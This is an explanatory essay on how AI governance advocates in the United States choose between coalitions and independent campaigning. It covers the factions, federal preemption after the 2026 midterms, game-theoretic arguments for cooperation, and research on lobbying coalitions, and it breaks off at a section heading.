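# Coalitions and independent advocacy in AI governance

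## The actors, what divides them and the forms cooperation takes

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Companies, research institutes, unions, parents' organisations, civil liberties lawyers and wealthy donors all try to shape it, alone or with others. A coalition is a set of groups that coordinate action on an agreed demand while remaining separate organisations. Independent advocacy means campaigning for one's own full position without clearing it with allies. An organisation can do both, for example by signing a joint letter against a bill and separately publishing a demand that half the other signatories would reject.

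In the United States, the choice between joining a coalition and advocating independently comes up constantly, because people want AI regulated for largely unrelated reasons. A parents' group wants to keep chatbots away from children, a union wants to protect its members' jobs, and a researcher fears that humans will lose control of the technology. Sometimes a single clause serves all of them, but more often each would write a different law and has to decide how much of it to give up for the others' support.

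### The groups

In her guide *The AI factions* (2026, last updated 6 November), Kate Gage sorts the American field into six groups: AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, the Tech Right and Pragmatists.

AI safety groups are mainly concerned with advanced AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces them to an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Their largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $530 million to the cause since 2016. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the cause in 2023, and the groups' concerns have since grown to include job loss and the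 concentration of power.

AI ethics groups prioritize present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. They came together in the mid-2010s around research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. Justen thinks they have since merged into a wider left-leaning camp that is hostile to AI in its current form and also objects to the energy, water and copyrighted work AI uses.

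There are populists on both the left and the right. In Gage's account, the AI Populists on the left care more about who controls AI than about what it is. Their backers include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and many of them want to halt the building of data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. MAGA Populists are part of Donald Trump's base. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes these skeptics as coming from the more religious and populist parts of the right, and as worried about workers, children and the power of Big Tech. They have little influence on the administration. Humans First, a conservative group that protests against data centers, says it speaks for the Trump base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political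 map*, 2026).

Opponents of regulation are concentrated in the Tech Right, the venture capitalists and officials around Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. They argue that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China, and they want one federal law in place of many state ones. Trade associations make a similar case in drier language. Libertarians fit less neatly into this group. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, for example, opposes a national ban on data centers but would leave towns free to refuse them. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* calls for a pro-AI majority of voters who disagree about almost everything else, and counts 30 percent of the electorate as its natural base.

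About the Pragmatists Gage says little more than that they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Unions and child-safety organisations have no faction of their own. They are spread across several, as are the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, funds the safety side in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to the Tech Right's network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it may be time to slow AI development down.

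Altman's remark comes from a second map, The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, which sorts individuals by the pace they favour. It labels executives "slow down", "in the middle", "speed up" or "shifted", and politicians "regulate" or "don't regulate". The Times puts the socialist-leaning Bernie Sanders and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley in the same category, while Gage's scheme separates left and right populists, who have different ideas of what the law is for. The Times also places Mark Zuckerberg in the middle, though Gage's September edition lists Meta's political network as the largest on the industry side. The Times map covers only people who build AI, pay for it or decide on its regulation, so it leaves out unions, ethics researchers and children's advocates. It is good for guessing how someone will vote on a bill, but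 Gage's map is better for guessing what an ally will ask for next.

Two sources describe Alliance for a Better Future differently, and neither description should carry too much weight. Gage lists it as a pro-AI group allied with the Tech Right's network. The American Conservative describes it as a socially conservative policy group, one of whose advisers likens unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

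### What they disagree about

Shared words hide some of the disagreement. In the September edition of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, "safety" means extinction risk to AI safety groups, bias and discrimination to AI ethics groups, and child safety to the MAGA camp, while the Tech Right sees it as a pretext for large firms to seek rules that hurt their rivals. A conflationary alliance is a coalition held together by a word or demand that its members understand differently. Members tend to discover these differences when someone has to draft a bill.

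Once the terms are clear, it helps to know whether two groups differ over values, facts or tactics, because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

Groups that want companies to answer for harm to children disagree about age checks, mainly because of their values. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to owe children a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fight for the Future call age checks an ID checkpoint on the internet. They disagree partly about how much privacy a well-designed check would take away, which is a factual question, but mostly about how much privacy is worth giving up, which no study will settle. That leaves them to bargain. They can leave age checks out of the joint demand, tie them to strict limits on stored data, or split on that one clause. The Center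 for Democracy and Technology chose to split, and signed a letter against age-verification mandates with Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right.

Other disputes are over facts. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he has spent years dismissing their warnings of existential danger as overblown, as Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. All three could want the same future and still disagree about how likely AI is to destroy it. Evidence can help with such disputes, and so can a careful record of where the two sides disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, wrote such a record with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI safety world. Demands for measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory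 testing or incident reports, also suit people who differ on the facts, since each side can expect the results to support its view.

Some allies share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Many AI Populists push for a moratorium on new data centers because they expect a slower buildout to allow time for a real policy framework. Others in the same camp think it is the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation. The two groups can divide the work without agreeing, provided that neither campaign hurts the other's chances. Other disputes about the moratorium come from conflicting interests. The building trades resist it because their members want the construction jobs, so a better argument about tactics will not change their position, though an offer of other work might.

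Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) splits people in AI safety into those who would race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as safely as they can, and those who would not race at all. The first group usually starts from a factual claim, that somebody will build it anyway, and derives a tactic from it. One reader who replied welcomed the distinction as the end of a conflationary alliance, while another worried that naming two camps would harden them. Several pointed to a further split among opponents of racing, between those who would never build superintelligence and those who would wait until it is safe. That difference is deep, but if, as one reply argued, both positions lead to the same demand today, the two groups don't have to resolve it yet.

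### Forms of cooperation, from loose to tight

"Working together" covers arrangements that ask very different things of a member.

- **Not attacking each other.** A group commits only to restraint. Even this has a price, since it means keeping quiet about an ally's faults, and groups often fail at it. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, writing as a tech campaigner on the left, complains that the better-funded AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us".
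- **Sharing information.** Groups pass on draft bills, vote counts or reports of incidents. Each has to be candid and keep confidences, but none has to take a position. Lawmakers do it as well: a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November 2026, plans to pool its members' contacts in industry and government when an AI system malfunctions.
- **Signing one letter.** The signatory answers for a text, and for the names beside its own, but owes nothing afterwards. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters in late 2025 against a federal override of state AI laws.
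- **Running a joint campaign.** Now there is money to pool, a message to keep to and, sooner or later, an amendment that someone must accept or refuse on everybody's behalf. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, draws on AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.
- **Adopting a common platform.** Members bind themselves across a range of issues, including some they would never have raised, and a member that departs from the line has to explain itself. This is hard even for organisations with a permanent shared structure. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought its building trades, teachers and screenwriters to a single position on AI.

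Forms of cooperation further down the list carry more obligations, but they don't necessarily do more damage to a group's reputation. Humans First signed no pact with the left, but liberals with anti-Trump signs came to its data center protests, and its critics now accuse it of being a front for liberals.

A blocking coalition agrees only on what it wants to stop, so looser forms of cooperation can be enough. In 2025, Sanders and his fellow senator Elizabeth Warren opposed a moratorium on state AI laws alongside Hawley and the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and none of them had to say what laws the states should pass. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

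### State law, federal law and election money

Congress and the state legislatures can both make law on AI, but Congress has passed no comprehensive statute, so the states have acted first. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

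Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. The Trump administration has so far acted without such a statute. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to override state law this way.

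Opinion on how to divide the work between the states and the federal government does not follow party. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate held on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers of the CCIA wanted one national standard, and Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. The outcome would affect allies unevenly. A group that cares only about catastrophe could accept a federal law that overrode state rules on discrimination, but those rules may be the main thing an AI ethics group has won.

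Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A statute needs a measurable threshold, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any such threshold will need revision as the most capable models improve.

Super PACs let one faction in a coalition spend on elections without asking its allies. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms by 6 November. Many operate alongside nonprofits that can raise money for the same cause, in some cases without disclosing their donors.

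### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries in line to be House speaker. Democrats also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more states.

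Democrats can now hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to pass what the White House asks for. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore rates preemption by Congress as far less likely than before. Passing laws is harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can hold up a vote, so on the present count Democrats need at least four Republican senators. Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029, and overriding it would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans. His executive order and the Justice Department task force remain in place, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out.

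Some congressional Democrats and Trump are far apart on superintelligence. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed her position. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence. Democrats also disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and taxes.

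The FRONTIER Act shows how the new party balance in Congress affects an existing partnership. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it together in July, with a clause that barred states from adding their own duties for developers in the areas the bill covers. In November Trahan began to rewrite that clause as a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She would not need his vote in the House, but the bill would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate.

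## Why cooperation is treated as the default

Writers on how movements should treat one another often take cooperation as the default, meaning that a group should work with, or at least not harm, groups with other values unless it has a specific reason not to. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, proposes a version of this rule. A group should help other value systems when it can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, give up small benefits to avoid doing them large harms, and stop if they work against it. It doesn't need to sympathize with what the other side wants. Tomasik's reasons are mostly self-interested, since a group that behaves this way should end up with more of what it wants.

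Four arguments support treating cooperation as the default. They fail under different conditions, so a group that rejects one still has to answer the other three.

### Gains from trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of hers if he stops eating meat, so each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about much more. People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the money to Oxfam.

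Two groups that rank the same laws differently can both gain by campaigning together. Suppose group A values a law requiring audits of AI models at 10 and a child-safety law at 2, while group B values them at 2 and 10. If each group campaigns alone for the law it prefers, and each law has a 0.2 chance of passing, each group's expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. If they campaign together for both laws and this raises each law's chance to 0.35, each group's expected value rises to 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 = 4.2.

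| Arrangement | Chance of audit law | Chance of child-safety law | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate campaigns | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Joint campaign that works | 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Joint campaign that adds nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Joint campaign that favours B's law | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

All of the gain comes from the higher chances of passage. If lawmakers pay no more attention to the two groups together than apart, A still expects 2.4, minus whatever it spends on meetings. A also has to watch where the coalition puts its effort. In the last row, A gives up five percentage points on its own law in exchange for twenty-five on B's, which leaves A's expected result unchanged and doubles B's.

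A can benefit from the deal even if it dislikes B's law. If A thought the child-safety law mildly harmful and valued it at −2, it would expect 1.6 from separate campaigns and 2.8 from a joint one that worked. The gain disappears only when A dislikes B's law as much as it likes its own.

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals who would otherwise fight for total control can both do better by compromising. For example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if habitats disappear. If victory is worth 100, defeat is worth 0 and the sides are evenly matched, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could offer to remove mainly the animals that ecologists care least about, such as insects, and each side might then get 60 for certain.

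Each side's share of the gains depends on its power. Tomasik would divide the gains roughly in proportion to each side's chance of winning an outright fight, and he accepts that this offends most people's sense of fairness. A small movement that expects to grow therefore has a reason not to settle early, though waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that. Deals may also break down when power shifts, as the one between Trahan and Obernolte over the FRONTIER Act may now do.

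It is less clear how often such deals are available. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Econlib (2009) replied that someone might have a comparative advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. Tomasik can answer the first point, since a side that is likely to win can demand a bigger share. But his answer works only if the two sides agree on the odds. If the ecologists and the welfarists each believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would value fighting at 70 and turn down a compromise worth 60.

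Some groups also gain little from a partial victory. Tomasik describes an agent that values a resource in proportion to the square of the amount it holds. Half the resource is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, so the agent prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare, but there may be some in AI governance. A campaigner who believes only a complete ban on superintelligence would prevent disaster could reasonably regard a partial ban as nearly worthless.

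Ord's main worry is what he calls counterfactual trust. A has to believe that B would not have backed the audit law without the deal. Since B values that law at 2, it might have backed it anyway, and A would then have given something up for nothing. Ord considers this harder to fix than ordinary cheating, because no contract can establish what somebody would otherwise have done. Kaufman's blog post *Counterfactual Trust* adds that money donated to a compromise cause can free up other people's money for aims the donor opposes.

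A group known to reward cooperation may also attract people who create problems so they can be rewarded for stopping. Ord imagines someone starting to eat meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) warns that threats and extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade. In lobbying, a group could invent an objection to a bill and then ask for something in return for dropping it.

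People outside a trade can also lose, because the trade only has to look good to those making it. If AI safety groups traded away state rules against discrimination for a federal law on catastrophic risks, AI ethics groups would be the outsiders. Ord expects the benefits of moral trade to outweigh such harms if people of all views take part, but that is a demanding condition in a field where some groups have far more money than others.

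Sometimes two groups would each rather work alone on their own bill than join the other's. Ord points out that they can still gain by taking turns, tossing a coin to decide whose project both work on, or compensating the group that gives way, for instance with donations to a cause it chooses. Taking turns suits legislative work well, but the group that helps first has to trust the other to return the favour.

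### Repeated dealing

Suppose group A spends this year's legislative session helping group B, and B must then decide whether to help A. In the short run, B does best by keeping what it has gained and going back to its own work. If both groups reason this way from the start, neither helps, and both do worse than if they had helped each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

To see when repetition solves the problem, suppose that in each round a group gets R = 3 when both help, P = 1 when neither does, T = 5 when it takes the other's help and gives none, and 0 when it helps and gets no help back. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a group gives to the next round compared with this one. This weight is low if the group is impatient or if the two groups may never deal with each other again.

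Now suppose both groups follow a policy called grim trigger: help until the other side fails to, then never help again. A group that keeps helping gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Helping is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

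δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose each side gets 3 per round while both cooperate, a side that cheats gets 5 once, and both get 1 per round after that. Cooperation can last only if δ, the weight each side gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 in total and cheating is worth 9. At δ = 0.3, cheating is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for cooperation.

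Mutual dislike raises the threshold for cooperation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, fan clubs for two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, share a fair. Each club can help publicise the whole event or work only on its own booth. Counting only its own sign-ups, a club gets 20 if both help, 15 if neither does and 25 if only its rival does. The formula requires a δ of 0.5. But if each club considers a sign-up for its rival half as bad as one for itself is good, the payoffs become 10, 7.5 and 20, and the required δ rises to 0.8. Groups that dislike each other can still cooperate, but they need to be much more confident of meeting again.

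Short horizons are a serious problem for this argument in AI policy. If a group thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next federal bill will settle its issue for good, its δ can be at most 0.4. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when two groups know exactly which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have particularly little reason to value favours due after that. Tomasik answers that even a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, which he treats as a one-shot contest, has many steps at which the competitors can reward or punish each other.

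Hidden cheating weakens the argument too. A group can sign a joint letter and then privately tell a senator's staff which clause it would be willing to drop. If its ally notices with probability q in each round, and the cheat keeps collecting 5 until then, the condition for cooperation becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]. For the payoffs above, this is 1/(1 + q). Cooperation therefore requires a δ of at least about 0.67 if the ally catches half of all cheating, and at least 0.8 if it catches a quarter. The essay advises against secret cheating anyway, because one slip can ruin a reputation. It also acknowledges that large organisations are hard to check on, because the effects of a policy change are diffuse and it is hard to tell a concession from something the organisation would have done anyway.

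Grim trigger is too harsh for real allies, who sometimes miss a vote by mistake. Tomasik draws a gentler lesson from political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which strategies competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The successful strategies cooperated first, responded in kind to both cooperation and cheating, and didn't try to outdo or trick their partners. Retaliation is necessary, and Tomasik thinks Barack Obama was wrong to keep making concessions to congressional Republicans for nothing in return. He also warns that cooperation is much harder to restore in larger groups, where one member's retaliation harms the innocent as well as the guilty. The two-group formula is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a coalition of fifteen.

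### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups that want the same thing can have reason to hold back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everybody. Each agent estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do good. The step happens if even one agent thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic agent decides the outcome.

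Suppose that five groups, none of them reckless or selfish, discover how to make an AI model help with a biological weapon, and that each considers publishing the method to prove that a law is needed. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each group has a 0.2 chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 0.67. With ten groups, it would be about 0.89. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N groups that each err with probability p.

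Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position become less likely to act alone, by enough to offset the bias. They can pool their information, set a higher bar for acting, or defer to a group decision even when they privately disagree. In a version of the model where the random error has a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. A majority vote also does well, because in the example at least three of the five groups would have to make the same mistake, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

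The same arithmetic counts against requiring unanimity. Suppose a joint warning about a dangerous product would be a good step, and each of the five groups has a 0.2 chance of wrongly objecting. If any group can veto the warning, there is a 67 percent chance that it will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and mention the vetoes held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Their argument therefore supports consulting allies and perhaps voting, but not letting any one ally veto what the others want to do.

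Most lobbying doesn't fit the model. A single group can publish a dangerous method, but it needs lawmakers to pass a law, and they can ignore a demand that other advocates think foolish. The numbers also hold only if groups make their mistakes independently, which AI safety groups that share a funder and read the same websites probably don't. If all five would make the same mistake, the chance that someone acts wrongly falls back to 0.2, but a vote among them wouldn't reduce it further.

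History also provides evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, for example, most officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in arguing against the principle. The original paper offers some replies: successes may be more memorable than failures, a vote that included the affected public might have backed Ellsberg, and past societies may have had such strong pressures to conform that a little excess unilateralism was useful.

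If funders, allies and companies already press an advocacy group to stay quiet, a rule of deferring to others would add to the existing bias toward silence. The case for deferring is strongest for acts that are hard to undo, such as releasing dangerous information, and fairly weak for an opinion article that others can rebut the next day.

### Reputation and the appearance of seeking power

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Considering Considerateness*, argue for being considerate in everyday matters such as honesty, friendliness and reliability. They define being considerate as being guided, to a significant degree, by how others would like to be treated. Being friendly to someone does little good directly, but the paper describes larger indirect effects of considerate behaviour on a person's own standing, trust within their community, the community's reputation with outsiders,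 and trust in society as a whole.

Belonging to a movement makes these effects larger. Colleagues remember bad behaviour that strangers would forget, and outsiders hold it against the whole group. A good reputation is slow to rebuild, and a movement that expects to grow passes its early habits on to later members. The paper was written for effective altruists, who have an extra problem because outsiders may suspect that people who judge actions by their outcomes are willing to lie or break rules for the greater good. The authors think such people should be more honest than ordinary morality demands, even volunteering the main arguments against their own position.

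Being considerate can also make it harder to draw attention to a neglected problem, since that can mean pestering people who would rather be left alone. Schubert and colleagues accept that someone may withdraw friendliness or help from a person who behaves badly, but they would maintain honesty and integrity even then, because observers take those as signs of how one treats everybody. They also accept that the case for considerateness is weaker for people who think the next few years matter most, because the benefits of a good reputation come slowly. They call their analysis cursory and don't measure any of these effects, so the paper gives a plausible reason to behave well towards allies and rivals but no way to estimate how much harm a public quarrel does.

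Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) applies a related worry to AI safety groups. Ngo argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants, and tries to keep research and models from being released. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more than most because its members focus on results, feel great urgency and concentrate on elites.

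Outsiders can't see people's motives, so they judge by who is gaining power and push back against them. Ngo's examples include hostile press coverage, complaints about billionaire funding, and the rise of an accelerationist movement that defends AI models anyone can download. He expects power struggles to get harder as more people realise what control over AI is worth, because some of the newcomers will be very good at winning them. He recommends informing the public and supporting safeguards against concentrated power, and thinks officials' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI. He also warns advocates against seeing it as their job to ensure a good outcome, because this tempts them to control everyone who might get in the way.

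Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and readers objected that his employer was seeking far more power than any of the groups he was criticising. One reader worried that advice to be cooperative could become advice to ask only for what the companies will accept. Ngo does say in his post that AI companies seek power too, but he adds that the public already expects it of them. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

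Other replies disputed the substance of Ngo's argument. One reader doubted that AI safety groups seek power more than environmental or political organisations do, and Ngo had no systematic comparison to offer. Another thought that accelerationists would have fought any proposal to slow AI down, however politely safety groups had treated them. Ngo replied that attacks on open models had helped turn anonymous internet accounts into an organised political force. Neither had evidence to show which explanation was right. Some readers also saw an important difference between asking a government to restrict AI and seizing control of it oneself. Ngo replied that such rules would often let AI safety people decide which models are allowed, and that outsiders will notice this whatever the intentions.

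A reader who later reviewed the post was more pessimistic and rated it at zero. The reviewer argued that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent, so good manners can't keep AI safety out of party conflict, and advocates have to choose between attention and bipartisan support. That looks too strong for 2025 and 2026, when Sanders and Hawley opposed the same moratorium on state laws and Republican state legislators defended their right to regulate. But the reviewer is probably right that advocates' behaviour is only one of several influences on polarisation, and perhaps not the largest.

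Joining a coalition at best partly answers Ngo's concern. A demand that unions, parents' groups and AI researchers all support is harder to portray as one faction's bid for control. But a coalition is also a way of accumulating power, and Ngo told his critics that being clever about it rarely lets movements avoid the resulting suspicion. Humans First attracted suspicion even though it had no formal alliance with the left.

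## What studies of lobbying coalitions have found

Political scientists have studied lobbying coalitions for about forty years, mostly in the United States and the European Union. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found that researchers define the term differently. Fifty-nine of the articles count groups as a coalition only if they coordinate their activity, and six require a formal joint organisation. Twelve include everyone on the same side of an issue, a definition that would count Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon as a coalition in 2025 because they opposed the same moratorium on state AI laws. Results from studies that use different definitions are hard to compare.

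### When groups ally

Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, treats a group as weighing how much it expects an alliance to improve its chances of success against the drawbacks of membership. Hojnacki tested this with a probit analysis, a statistical method for yes-or-no choices, and interviews with the groups' representatives.

Alliances looked most worthwhile to groups that saw a strong organised opposition, or that thought a particular member was pivotal to success. They also appealed to groups with "expressive" interests, whose supporters care more about standing up for a cause than about material gain. The drawbacks of joining were likely to outweigh the benefits when a group had only a narrow interest in the issue and its potential allies seemed to have little to contribute. For example, an actors' union that wanted only a ban on cloned voices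 from an AI bill could lobby for that clause without joining an alliance.

A major drawback of joining a coalition is the fear of losing a distinct identity. Advocacy groups need members, donors and officials to know what they do, and a group that is one of forty names on a letter will struggle to claim credit for the result. This is probably worst for groups that resemble each other, such as two AI safety groups that can easily agree on a text but may be applying to the same funder.

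Political institutions also affect whether lobbyists form coalitions. For *Networking vs. Allying*, Mahoney (2007) interviewed 149 lobbyists working on a random sample of 47 issues in the United States and the European Union, and found that those in the EU formed formal coalitions much less often. The interviews suggest that democratic accountability may explain the difference. Members of Congress have to face voters, so they highly value a show of broad support, while many of the officials who draft EU law never stand for election. Lessons from American AI campaigns may therefore not apply well in Brussels.

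Pritoni and colleagues also reviewed 16 articles that tested 77 hypotheses about why individual groups join coalitions. The evidence supported about 78 percent of the hypotheses about the issue or about the group itself, compared with 62.5 percent of those about the wider political system. These rates may be inflated, since journals tend to prefer positive results. Pritoni and colleagues conclude that groups are more likely to ally when an issue is prominent and contested, when they are ideologically inclined to share resources, and when a third party brings them together.

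The evidence is less clear on whether coalitions are a "weapon of the weak". Most studies found that weaker groups rely on them more, but a significant minority found the opposite. A group may need a minimum of staff and money before it can take part in a coalition.

### Whether coalitions win more often

Some of the studies in the review found that groups in coalitions had more success, and others found that they had less. This may be partly because groups choose when to ally. If they ally mainly when the opposition is strong, their coalitions will lose often even if allying helps.

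If groups ally mostly in hard fights, a researcher who compares win rates can conclude that alliances do harm even when they help. Suppose there are 100 hard fights and 100 easy ones. A group working alone wins 10 percent of the hard fights and 50 percent of the easy ones, and an alliance adds ten percentage points in either case. If groups ally in 80 of the hard fights and 20 of the easy ones, the alliances win 28 of their 100 fights and the groups working alone win 42 of theirs.

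Success is also hard to measure. A coalition will look influential if it asks for something lawmakers already intended to do. It will also look influential if it weakens its demand until nobody objects, because researchers usually compare the outcome with what the coalition asked for, not with what each member wanted before joining.

### Whether diverse coalitions do better

Researchers have learned more by asking which coalitions succeed. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) is about advocates for the poor in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. Phinney argues that these groups made up for their lack of resources by lobbying with unlike partners, chosen issue by issue. The partners brought different kinds of resources, and together they could give lawmakers information that none could give alone.

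One fight of that period was over the "family cap", a proposal to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Antipoverty groups opposed it because it would make families poorer, and abortion opponents opposed it because they expected it to lead to more abortions. The Senate removed the cap from its bill in September 1995. Welfare reform still became law the next year, over the objections of many advocates for the poor.

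The usual explanation for the success of such alliances is that legislators learn something about a bill when habitual opponents agree on it. A legislator can't study every bill closely and wants to know whether voting for one will cause trouble later. If a business association and a consumer group that normally fight each other both endorse a bill, it is probably acceptable to a wide range of people.

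Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50 percent chance of being broadly acceptable, and knows that each of two groups endorses 80 percent of acceptable bills and 40 percent of the rest. One endorsement doubles the odds that the bill is acceptable, which raises the probability to 67 percent. A second endorsement doubles the odds again and raises the probability to 80 percent, but only if the second group judged the bill independently. If it endorses whatever the first group endorses, its endorsement gives the legislator no new information.

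Trades between allies can weaken this signal. Suppose a union endorses an audit law only because an AI safety group has promised to back a jobs bill in return. A legislator who knows about the deal learns little more than that the union finds audits acceptable.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, tested when diversity helps lobbying coalitions succeed, using 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than less diverse ones on issues that many lobbyists were working on, but less successful on issues that few were working on. Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about a backlash when an issue is prominent, so a diverse coalition's support reassures them more, and that outside pressure gives the coalition's members a reason to settle their differences. When an issue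 gets little attention, members still have to overcome those differences, but policymakers need less reassurance.

A federal bill on frontier AI is clearly a prominent issue in late 2026. The required format for companies' incident reports is probably not prominent, so a few like-minded groups might do better than a broad alliance when lobbying on it.

### Evidence from Congress

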